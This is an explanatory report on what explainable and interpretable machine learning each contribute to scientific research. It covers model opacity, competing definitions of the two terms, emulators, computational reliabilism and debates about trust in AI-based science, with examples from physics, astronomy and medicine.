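# Explainable and interpretable AI in scientific research: what each contributes to learning about nature

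## What do scientists use machine-learning models for, and what makes a model opaque?

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict new cases. Scientists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and identify likely planets around other stars. Many of the models that predict best are opaque, meaning that the people who use them cannot readily tell how the models work or why they produce a particular output. This is a drawback in science, where researchers usually want to learn something about nature as well as make accurate predictions.

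There are two main ways of dealing with it. A researcher can train the opaque model anyway and then apply a separate method that gives an account of its outputs or workings. Such an account is a post-hoc explanation, and the field that develops these methods goes by the name of explainable AI, or XAI. Or the researcher can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. (Authors disagree about what both words should mean.)

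### A model, its parameters and its training

A botanist wants to predict a seedling's height from its age and guesses that the two are proportional: height = w × age. Age is the input, height is the output or prediction, and w is a parameter, a number estimated from the data. If w starts at 0.3 and the first seedling is ten days old and 5 cm tall, the model predicts 3 cm, which is 2 cm too low. A loss function turns that error into a score. Here the score is the square of the error, so the loss is 4.

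Training means changing w to lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −2 × age × error, or −40, so increasing w will lower the loss. The learning algorithm multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.001, and subtracts the result from w. Now w is 0.34, the prediction is 3.4 cm and the loss is 2.56. After a few dozen repetitions, w settles close to 0.5. The botanist then tests the model on seedlings not used in training and keeps it if its predictions are accurate. Anyone can see from the finished model that seedlings grow about half a centimetre a day.

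A neural network goes through much the same procedure with far more parameters, most of them called weights. Each unit in the network, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write the training step for a single weight as

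new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ)

where ε is the learning rate. This is the botanist's rule again, except that the slope for each weight now depends on the current values of potentially all the others.

A trained network can be opaque even when nothing in it is hidden. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Once it is trained, the programmer can print all of its millions of weights and record what every neuron does with any image. Yet nobody they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights.

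They argue that a network is opaque because it is hard to summarise briefly, and that this is because the world it was trained on is hard to summarise. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing the board game Go well, and a few good rules leave out most of what a strong player needs. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were hard to compress below about 100,000 parameters, and 100,000 numbers are hardly easier to understand than several million.

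Lillicrap and Kording rely heavily on the idea that understanding requires a compact description, which they present as practitioners' experience and do not prove. They also allow that someone might eventually find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Seven years later, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes networks as structurally transparent but not understood.

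### What researchers want from a model

Whether this matters depends on the researcher's goal. *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) starts from three familiar goals and argues that a fourth is important.

- Describing means picking out the pattern that characterises a phenomenon. Neuroscientists train models to distinguish the brain-scan signatures of fear and excitement.
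- Predicting means saying what a new observation will show, as when astronomers work out the probable location of a planet outside the solar system.
- Explaining means saying why the data came out as they did. The causal link between smoking and lung cancer is Zednik and Boelsen's example.
- Exploring means looking for starting points, candidate explanations or better-defined targets before there is a settled hypothesis to test. Particle physicists do this when they search collision data for traces of new physics using methods that need no labelled examples.

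A model can achieve one scientific goal, such as prediction, without achieving another, such as explanation. In 2020 the AlphaFold2 network, from Google's DeepMind, predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences more accurately than decades of traditional modelling had. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, quote Greg Bowman, director of the protein-simulation project Folding@home, who complains that AlphaFold does not explain how proteins fold. They add that the network's activation patterns may contain some representation of the folding process. If so, researchers would still have to extract it.

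Some statisticians and computer scientists have only ever wanted models to predict well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of statistical modeling, one that builds models to learn how inputs relate to outcomes and one that looks for a function that predicts well. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, also put prediction first. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) draws on both to argue that opacity hinders only a narrow set of scientific goals. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) holds that scientific discovery depends entirely on moving beyond prediction to explanation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since explanation could well be one of the few goals that opacity hinders, and the one many scientists care about most.

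The predicting culture has spread. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched a large database of scholarly work for 255 machine-learning terms and found at least one in the title or abstract of about 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. Such papers make up 15% of the database's publications in computer science, 6% in engineering, 5% in neuroscience and 3% in medicine. During the 1990s, they made up less than 2% in every broad domain of research.

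The figure of 4.9 million papers does not measure how many use opaque models. It includes papers that mention linear and logistic regression, old statistical methods whose results a trained person can read much as the botanist reads w. Logistic regression is the most common term, appearing in 11% of the papers, while "neural network" appears in 7% and "deep learning" (the use of networks with many layers) in 4%. The count may also include papers that mention a method in the abstract without using it, and it misses papers that name their method only in the body. Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four domains that Méndez Isla and colleagues compare, while the two kinds of regression have slowed to the general rate of growth or below it. Regression's share has fallen most steeply in the health, life and social sciences, and researchers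 in health and social science used to insist on models people could read.

### What opacity is

The term "opaque" came into the philosophy of science through computer simulation. Paul Humphreys observed in 2004 that a simulation goes through so many steps between its initial and final states that nobody can inspect most of them. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. He borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

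Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks the definition runs into trouble when we ask which elements are relevant. If a scientist divides a climate simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the model at each date, there are few enough pieces to know, so the simulation does not count as opaque. If the pieces are single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters, so the simulation again does not count as opaque. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by tying opacity to whether people can survey all the steps that justify a result, which in practice means checking them by hand. Beisbart finds that also too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

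Beisbart wrote about simulations, but his proposal suits neural networks better than the older definitions do. Someone could check every multiplication in a small network by hand and still not know why it answered "cat". The proposal also makes opacity a matter of degree, which seems right. It fits the philosopher Eric Winsberg's remark that the people who build climate models do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, use Winsberg's version of the idea to argue that simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque even without machine learning.

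Doboszewski and Elder report Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from scale and complexity, from a user's lack of technical training, and from corporate or state secrecy. COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because its owner keeps it private, although its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. Secrecy used to be a marginal worry in science, but it has become a larger one since 2022 as researchers have turned to commercial language models. Méndez Isla and colleagues note that investigators control the prompts for these models but cannot access the weights or the training data.

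Even people with full access to a model may ask different questions about it. Some want to know why it gave a particular output. They are asking for reasons, which Zednik and Boelsen take to be features of the world that the model has come to track. For example, Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, might predict diabetes for a patient because she is overweight, which they count as a good reason, or because she is old, which they count as a bad one. Others want to know how the model works internally, as a software developer must to fix a bug. Zednik and Boelsen think scientists generally do not need to know this, except for cognitive scientists, who may want to know what algorithm a network has acquired so that they can test whether brains use something similar.

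Both questions concern the finished model, but the process that produced it can be opaque too. Stein and Raidl argue that philosophers have neglected this. They use "prediction opacity" to mean that we don't know which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" to mean that we don't understand how its weights change during training. The botanist's model has no learning opacity, since w ends up near 0.5 wherever it starts. Training a network is more sensitive to small changes. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network trained successfully with one scheme for choosing the initial weights and failed to train at all with another, though the two schemes differed in a single number. In a second experiment, researchers altered one training image too slightly for a person to see, and the network's predictions flipped for 16 of 30 test images.

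Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback between each weight and the state of the whole network, and sensitivity to the training data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so they suspect that some of the opacity will remain. Their view is in tension with Lillicrap and Kording's claim that we "undeniably understand" the short code that trains a network. Both views are probably partly right, since one can understand a rule without being able to foresee what thousands of applications of it will do. The practical worry for scientists is that a pattern found in one trained network might be missing from another that started from different weights.

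### Kinds of understanding and explanation

Philosophers usually separate understanding from knowing isolated facts, and this distinction can help explain what a researcher gains by getting past a model's opacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining and know very little else, whereas what people understand tends to be connections.

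Scurvy, the disease that killed sailors on long voyages, illustrates the main varieties of understanding. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject. A physician who sees how diet, vitamin C, wound healing and the length of voyages are connected has objectual understanding of scurvy. Explanatory understanding is understanding why a particular thing happened, such as why a sailor's gums bled. They bled because months without fresh food had left him short of vitamin C, which the body needs to make sound collagen, the protein that holds its tissues together. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart describes explanatory understanding as something like grasping a correct explanation, and objectual understanding as something like grasping enough of the relations that unify a domain.

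Explanations also differ in how much they claim. A how-possibly explanation describes what could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. Many eighteenth-century physicians thought scurvy was a kind of rotting that acids could halt, which was a reasonable how-possibly explanation. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sick sailors different remedies, including vinegar, dilute sulphuric acid, and oranges and lemons. The two men given fruit recovered fastest and the other acids helped far less, which counted against acidity as the cure. The how-actually explanation was not available until chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930.

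*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a dispute between factivists, who hold that genuine understanding needs completely true explanations, and non-factivists, who think an imperfect approximation can be enough. For example, a ship's captain who believed that acids prevent scurvy would have kept the crew healthy with lemons but lost them to the disease with vinegar. A non-factivist would presumably want to know where the approximation holds before crediting the captain with any understanding of scurvy.

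*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also sets out three questions that the philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes: how a model works, how a phenomenon could come about, and why it actually does. The first question is about the model, and the other two are about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, borrow Sullivan's related distinction between understanding of a model and understanding with it, and say that scientists who explain their models want the second kind.

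It is easy to mistake an account of how a model makes its predictions for an account of the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a network trained on old ships' logs predicts outbreaks of scurvy almost without error, mainly from the number of weeks since the last port. In a correct account of the network, weeks at sea would be the most important input. But weeks at sea matter because the fresh food runs out, and a reader who took the account of the network for an account of the disease might look for something harmful in the sea air.

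## What do "explainable" and "interpretable" mean?

Engineers usually use "explainable" and "interpretable" for two different approaches. For example, an engineer could keep the network that predicts scurvy from old ships' logs and explain it by fitting a second, simpler model to its predictions, to see roughly what drives them. The simpler model is called a surrogate model, and it provides a post-hoc explanation. Or the engineer could replace the network with a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the ship has been at sea for more than ten weeks. The tree is interpretable by design, because anyone can trace a prediction through it without a second model.

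*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is a classic statement of how the two terms differ. Most people in the field use "explanation" to mean a separate model meant to reproduce most of what an opaque model does. An interpretable model has a restricted form. For example, it may use only a few inputs, or its output may have to rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability could cover every field, because using few inputs helps in some fields but not in others.

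She also points out that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and she thinks the word can mislead even about the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Rudin prefers to call such a surrogate a summary of predictions.

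Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They surveyed about 400 publications and complained that researchers use the words interchangeably. In their account, interpretability is a passive characteristic that comes from a model's design, while explainability is an active one that involves procedures to clarify what the model does. Yet their glossary defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which mixes the two words up again. They also make explainability relative to an audience, which seems right, since a decision tree full of medical terms may be clear to a physician but useless to the patient.

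Readability by design is also a matter of degree. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) rate common kinds of model from 1 to 5 for how readable they are without further analysis. Linear regression gets 5, a decision tree 4 and a neural network 1. Researchers often combine many trees to get better predictions, but the combined model is less readable than a single tree.

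### A model's structure and its scientific content

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use the words differently. They use interpretability to describe a model's structure, specifically whether people can understand, at least approximately, how it gets from inputs to outputs. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content, and depends on whether people can connect what they have understood about the model to existing knowledge in the field. A model can acquire either property by design or through analysis after training. A post-hoc method can therefore make a network more interpretable, whereas in Rudin's usage it can only explain the network.

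Newton's law of gravity is their example of a very interpretable model. It gives the force between two masses as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is the only parameter. A reader can see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, and that G sets the strength of gravity. A physicist can even work out from the form of the law that planets may follow closed orbits, whatever the value of G. Gambhir and colleagues therefore count the law as equally interpretable whether G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, its measured value in standard units, or 1. Whether a value is the right one is a question about the world, and so belongs with scientific content.

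A model might have both properties, only one, or neither. Gambhir and colleagues classify Newton's law of gravity, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics as having both. Whether Newton's law has both seems to depend on the date. In 1687 Newton could not say why the force weakens with the square of the distance. Physicists could not derive the law from a deeper theory until Einstein published general relativity in 1915.

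Models that are interpretable but not explainable are fairly common. Researchers can display the patterns that a layer of an image-recognition network responds to, and often cannot match those patterns to anything physical. The clearest case involves no machine learning at all. A dark matter halo is a clump of invisible matter, held together by gravity, in which galaxies form. Astrophysicists describe how its density ρ falls with distance r from the centre using the Navarro–Frenk–White formula, named after the three people who fitted it to simulations in the 1990s:

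ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ) × (1 + r/rₛ)²]

The formula has two parameters, a characteristic density ρₛ and a scale radius rₛ. Well inside the scale radius, halving the distance from the centre roughly doubles the density. Well outside it, doubling the distance cuts the density to about an eighth. So anyone with school algebra can say what each parameter does. The formula fits simulated halos across a wide range of masses and in several cosmological models, but nobody has derived it from first principles. Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, list some attempts, based on mergers between halos or the generation of entropy, and report no consensus.

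They also built a neural network that compresses a three-dimensional map of a simulated halo into a few numbers and uses only those numbers to predict the density at any distance. Two numbers were enough out to the conventional edge of the halo, matching the formula's two parameters, but the region beyond required a third.

Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2023), in *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, then examined how the network's numbers relate to the way halos grow. They used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The network had been given only present-day halos, yet one of its numbers carried information about a halo's early growth, and another about how fast the halo had gained mass over roughly the past five billion years. They suggest that halos may have similar profiles because they have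 similar histories. This is an association found in simulations, and why the histories are similar still needs explaining. But it connects the shape of halos to something physicists know about, which makes the old formula from the 1990s a little more explainable, though no more readable than it already was.

This network is also hard to classify under the engineers' scheme. Its designers forced all the information through a few numbers so that people could study them, which is interpretability by design. But neural networks produce those numbers and turn them into predictions, and the team had to analyse the numbers after training to learn what they represented.

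Gambhir and colleagues consider some models neither interpretable nor explainable, including commercial language models whose weights users cannot inspect. They regard these more as assistants to science than as scientific models. Oddly, they mention AlphaFold under the same heading, while noting that its designers built in a biological fact: parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. If people can say that much about how AlphaFold works and why, it is to some degree both interpretable and explainable.

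That leaves models that are explainable but not interpretable, and Gambhir and colleagues hold that in general there are none. Their reason is that explaining comes second. A researcher must first identify some component or behaviour of a model, which is already a partial interpretation, before relating it to knowledge of the field. They consider two apparent exceptions:

- Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Physicists calculate its predictions as a series of ever finer corrections, and the tenth round would involve nearly impossible integrals. They could still identify how the result varies with the strength of the force, and connect that to the theory.
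- An emulator is a network trained as a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. Its inner workings may be opaque, but researchers can add noise to its inputs or push it to extreme cases, and use the underlying physics to understand where it fails.

These replies save the rule by defining "interpretable" very weakly. If watching how a model responds to different inputs is enough, almost any model a person can run is partly interpretable, and the rule excludes very little. The rule is still a good point about the order of work, since a researcher has to find something in a model before comparing that finding with nature.

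The definition of explainability raises a harder problem because it depends on existing knowledge, which a discovery goes beyond. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas and is given data on gravity before the 1920s. It returns Newton's expression for gravitational energy plus an unfamiliar term that varies as 1/r³. A physicist of the time could attribute the extra term to the program's preference for simple formulas, trust the result less, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. This last response would have been correct, because general relativity contains a term of this form, but the formula would have been unexplainable when the program produced it.

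### The words reversed

*Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) uses the two words almost the other way round. In that paper, explainability is how well people can describe a model's internal mechanics, and interpretability is how well people can use the model to learn about the world, for instance to discover causes and effects. The paper acknowledges that usage is inconsistent and treats the distinction as more important than the labels.

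Their example of a model that predicts without giving much understanding is the old astronomy of epicycles, in which planets move on small circles whose centres move on larger ones. People can follow how such a model works, but they cannot learn from it why planets move as they do. In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, the epicycles are interpretable but not explainable. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues would make the same complaint by calling them explainable but not interpretable.

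The reversal is not exact, because Pion-Tonachini and colleagues want researchers to ask what would happen under different conditions and to check whether a model holds far from the data used to build it, as well as to connect it to existing knowledge. Newton's mechanics held, whereas astronomers who used epicycles had to keep adding more as new observations came in. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues argue that most explainable AI can provide this kind of insight only incidentally, because its methods pick out the parts of the data that helped the model predict accurately.

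Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, had already put the two terms in the order that Gambhir and colleagues prefer, with transparency before them. A method is transparent if its designer can describe and justify how it works. Neural networks are only partly transparent because, although anyone can write down their equations, designers often choose the number and size of the layers by rule of thumb. Interpretability means presenting some of a model's properties in terms that people understand. Explainability requires interpretations, knowledge of the field and a definite question, so an algorithm alone usually cannot supply it. For example, a pathologist who asks why a network labelled a cell cancerous needs a different answer from one who asks why it labelled a nearly identical cell healthy.

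Roscher and colleagues call a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction an interpretation. They say it becomes part of an explanation only when a scientist applies knowledge of the subject to it. Many engineers would call the heat map itself an explanation.

Neuroscientists also use "interpretable" in another sense, because they treat artificial networks as hypotheses about the brain. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, say that AI researchers want to know how a network's components contribute to its output. For a neuroscientist, the components must also correspond to something in neuroscience, such as a brain area or the feedback from higher areas to lower ones. If one layer of a network detects curved edges, knowing this might satisfy an AI researcher, but a neuroscientist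 would want to know which part of the visual system the layer stands for, if any. Kar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of research can proceed independently. Their neuroscientific sense is closer to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, but stricter, because parts of the model must match parts of the brain.

The US standards agency NIST (2021) offers another version, arguing that the words name distinct requirements for machine-learning systems. According to FinRegLab's summary of that work, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explainability is the ability to describe the process behind an output, which mainly helps developers. Interpretability is the ability to put the output in context for the people who use or regulate the system. For example, interpretability helps a bank customer understand what a credit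 score means for a loan application without learning how the model works.

### Explaining the model or explaining its success

Researchers disagree about the terms, but understanding a model is different from using it to understand the world. Wetzel and colleagues use "interpretation" for both, and warn that interpreting an algorithm does not necessarily lead to understanding the phenomenon being studied.

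Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, base their account on this difference. In a narrow sense, they say, explainable AI explains how a model works. In a broad sense, it can also explain what makes the model succeed, namely the processes in the world that produce the patterns it relies on.

Their toy example of explainable AI in the narrow sense uses LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate model around a single prediction and shows which inputs mattered most to it. Researchers might apply LIME to cases they already understand well. For the scurvy network, these could be voyages whose outbreaks historians can explain, and researchers could check whether the network relied on sensible inputs. After checking enough voyages, they might form a general picture of how the network behaves.

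Now suppose the researchers already trust the network's predictions, aren't interested in how it works and know little about scurvy. They apply LIME in the same way, but search the results for a pattern that suggests a cause. Perhaps long voyages count heavily towards an outbreak except on ships that carried lemons. This example illustrates the broad sense. The method and its output can be identical in the two cases, but the researchers have different background knowledge and ask a different question. In the second case they gain a hypothesis about scurvy, which Boge and Mosig think the researchers should be able to test.

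Some methods serve only one of the two purposes. Particle physicists have used a statistical technique called data planing to remove information about certain physical quantities from a network's training data. The network then performed badly, although supplying the same quantities explicitly had hardly improved it, so it had evidently been deriving them from the data. Boge and Mosig class this as explainable AI in the broad sense only, because it showed what information the network used but not how the network obtained or stored it. They class the information bottleneck framework, which studies how networks compress their inputs, as explainable AI in the narrow sense only, because it can explain how a network learns to handle new cases without revealing what the network has found.

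The information a network uses is arguably still a fact about the network, so Boge and Mosig's distinction is better understood as one between what a model has learned and how it works. Zednik and Boelsen draw a similar distinction between asking for a model's reasons and asking about its internal workings. What a model has learned may be a quirk of its data, so even with explainable AI in the broad sense, researchers start from the model and still have to work out whether what it learned holds in nature.

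The distinction also differs from the one engineers draw between explaining a model afterwards and building a readable one. The halo formula is readable by design, but physicists still cannot say why halos have that shape. LIME is applied to opaque models after training, but may still point researchers towards a cause. The table shows how the main authors use the words.

| Author | "Explainable" or "explanation" | "Interpretable" | What people understand |
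|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A second model imitates an opaque one | The model has a readable form from the start | The model, in both cases |
| Gambhir and colleagues | People can link the model to known science | People can follow the model's structure | Explainable: its scientific content; interpretable: the model |
| Pion-Tonachini and colleagues | People can describe the model's mechanics | People can learn about the world through the model | Explainable: the model; interpretable: the world |
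| Roscher and colleagues | Interpretation plus knowledge of the field and a goal | People can grasp some of the model's properties | Explainable: its results or the data, in scientific terms; interpretable: the model |
| Kar and colleagues | Little separated from "interpretable" | In AI, parts account for the output; in neuroscience, they match the brain | The model, or the brain |
| Boge and Mosig | Narrow: how the model works; broad: also why it succeeds | Used of readable outputs from explanation methods | Narrow: the model; broad: also the world |

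The rest of this report uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as engineers do. An interpretable model is designed to be readable, and explaining a model means applying a separate method to it after training. Neither term implies that anyone has explained the target phenomenon, the part of nature that researchers use the model to study.

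## Which scientific goals can an opaque model serve?

A researcher who neither explains an opaque model nor replaces it with a readable one can still do a good deal of science with it. How much depends on the goal. Gambhir and colleagues place the goals of physicists on a chart with two axes: how far people need to follow a model's structure, and how far they need to connect the model to established science. (These are the properties they call interpretability and explainability.)

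| Goal | Need to follow the structure | Need to connect it to known science |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | High | High |
| Modelling from first principles | Low | High |
| Fast stand-ins for slow simulations | Low | High |
| Workflows that other groups can reproduce | High | Lower |

They leave one corner of the chart empty because they think every scientific goal requires at least one of the two properties. Even a researcher who only wants the best score on a benchmark has to know something about the model. For example, a look-up table of all the training examples gets a perfect score on them but can't predict anything else.

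A first-principles simulation, as in the second row, can be opaque even though physicists wrote its equations. Simulating the forces between quarks involves so much computation that nobody can follow it from start to finish. Physicists accept this because they know which theory the program implements. The same reasoning makes opaque networks acceptable in the third row.

### Emulators

Suppose a cosmologist has a simulation that predicts how galaxies cluster from a few numbers, such as the density of matter in the universe. Each run takes days, and finding the density that best fits the observed galaxies might take a million runs. So the cosmologist runs the simulation for a few thousand settings, trains a network, called an emulator, to reproduce the results, and uses it for the settings in between. To check the emulator, the cosmologist compares its predictions with runs held back from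 training.

When a neural network emulates a simulation, the network's opacity does little harm, because the simulation contains the scientific explanation. Anyone who wants to know why more matter produces more clusters can consult the simulation's equations. Gambhir and colleagues ask only that an emulator reproduce the original accurately with a fraction of the computation, and that researchers know where it stops working. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the philosopher Helen Meskhidze goes further, arguing that cosmologists can gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside simulations, since the simulations already represent the physical features that matter.

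An emulator also inherits its simulation's errors, and comparing it with held-back runs will not reveal them. Doboszewski and Elder describe a related case, in which cosmologists used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes to train networks that worked in the opposite direction. From data on a single galaxy, a network could estimate the density of matter in its universe to within about 10%. But networks trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Presumably the two families differ in something the networks relied on, in which case at least one family also differs from the real universe. Because the networks are opaque, nobody could easily identify the difference.

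Black hole imaging raises the same worry. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced a sharper version of the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, learned what such images look like from 30,720 snapshots of simulated plasma. Astronomers have a class of simulations that reproduces that black hole's properties, but none of their simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy passes all eleven of the observational tests they set. Training a method like PRIMO on simulations of our galaxy's black hole would be risky because those simulations are in doubt, even though PRIMO is not a neural network and Doboszewski and Elder don't consider it especially opaque.

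### Trusting an output

When a model isn't backed by a simulation, scientists need some other reason to believe its predictions. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that a scientist may believe an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and rejects the requirement that somebody be able to show how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán and Formanek had developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). The view adapts an older theory in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who reads the time from a good watch is justified in believing it without knowing how watches work.

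*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* groups Durán's indicators of an algorithm's reliability under three headings: how robustly engineers have designed and maintained the algorithm, whether it implements accepted theory or has passed expert scrutiny, and how scientific communities have come to accept it. The last seems the weakest evidence, since a community can accept a bad method.

Reliabilists face a harder problem when a model does well in tests for the wrong reasons. Emanuele Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that classifies medical images as cancerous using non-medical information accidentally left in them. If the test images contain the same information, the network will score well and then fail at another hospital. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, reports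 two related objections from other philosophers. Scientists may need to know whether a model obeys certain principles before they can judge its reliability, and they may find it harder to estimate the uncertainty of an opaque model. Durán could correctly reply that the cancer network was never reliable, but the hospital needs to find this out before it uses the network on patients.

Doboszewski and Elder offer four conditions as a practical way of finding out. The first two apply to any algorithm, the third to domains scientists have already explored, and the fourth to new ones.

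- The training data should include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and not only the ones researchers expect.
- Researchers should keep track of any bias that their choices in building the algorithm may introduce.
- They should test the algorithm where they already have results from other methods.
- Where they have no such results, the algorithm's output should agree with the output of independent methods.

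They illustrate the first three with a search for asteroids, which leave trails across images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails. Astronomers used the volunteers' classifications to train a network on Google's cloud service and ran it on the whole archive. The network found 2,487 further candidates, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them by their own analysis. Of the confirmed trails, 670 matched known objects. Nobody knew how the network recognised a trail, but the astronomers could recognise one themselves, so they could discard the other 786 candidates.

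Astronomers who study black holes have a strong reason to want opaque models, because they collect data faster than they can analyse it. In 2019, the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio dishes, published an image of the M87 black hole from 2017 data. An image from 2018 data followed in 2024, and one from 2021 data in 2025. Doboszewski and Elder think opaque neural networks could speed up the analysis of repeated observations of the same black holes, where the results can be compared with earlier images. They see little need to explain the networks in such cases.

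The fourth condition extends a practice that astronomers already follow without machine learning. They trust that the M87 black hole has a ring around it because several imaging methods agreed on the ring, but they don't trust the positions of bright spots on it, which varied from method to method. This is sensible, but it limits what an opaque model can do by itself. Doboszewski and Elder would consider a detection rather unreliable if it rested mainly on machine learning, without independent evidence or a separate argument that the method is reliable.

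Some outputs can be checked so thoroughly that the model's reliability hardly matters. Suppose an AI model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step, and the proof passes. A mathematician still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. If it does, mathematicians can accept the theorem regardless of how the model found the proof or how often its other proofs fail.

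Empirical science rarely offers a check as easy or as conclusive as this. The asteroid search comes fairly close, since an expert can look at each candidate. A forecast of the climate in 2100 is at the other extreme, because nobody can compare it with the outcome in time for the comparison to be useful. In such cases scientists must rely on evidence about the model, such as its past record.

### Does science need someone to answer for the model?

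Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises an objection that applies even to models with a good track record. Modern research is collaborative, and members of a team depend on work they cannot check themselves. Many philosophers think this requires more than the kind of reliance people place on a watch. They think it requires trust, which is possible only in someone who is accountable for what they do. An AI model is not accountable, and Koskinen argues that the scientists who use an opaque one cannot fully answer for it because they do not know on what basis it sorted their data.

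In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies to Koskinen that human minds are opaque too. Suppose a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to justify this, she points to protein deposits in a certain region and mentions her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. Other scientists would accept her answer, although neither they nor she can be sure that nothing else influenced her. If Koskinen requires a full account of the process behind a conclusion, nobody can trust human scientists either. If a justification like the neuroradiologist's is enough, developers may be able to provide something similar for a model.

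Koskinen responds, in a passage Peters quotes, that scientists can make public everything others need to evaluate a conclusion, whereas post-hoc explanations of a model fall short of that. So the two disagree partly about how good such explanations are. Peters rejects the demand for full transparency, but besides reliability he wants scientific experts to help design a model, AI experts to validate it, developers to monitor it, and post-hoc explanations to be understandable and reasonably faithful to it. A model that nobody had explained would fail that standard, however accurate it was.

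The comparison with the neuroradiologist is a good reply to the demand for a complete account of how a conclusion was reached. It is less convincing on accountability, since she can lose her licence for negligence and a model cannot. Peters assigns that responsibility to the developers, who choose the training data, test the model and decide whether to retrain it. *Of Opaque Oracles* instead argues that scientists can depend on an opaque system without the kind of trust Koskinen has in mind, and uses the protein-predicting network AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to her view.

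Ratti asks what scientists need to control, and the answer varies with their goal. He proposes two conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Tracking means that a method responds to the standards of the field, and tracing means that some scientist can follow how the method reached its result. For instance, biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain how the final product came about.

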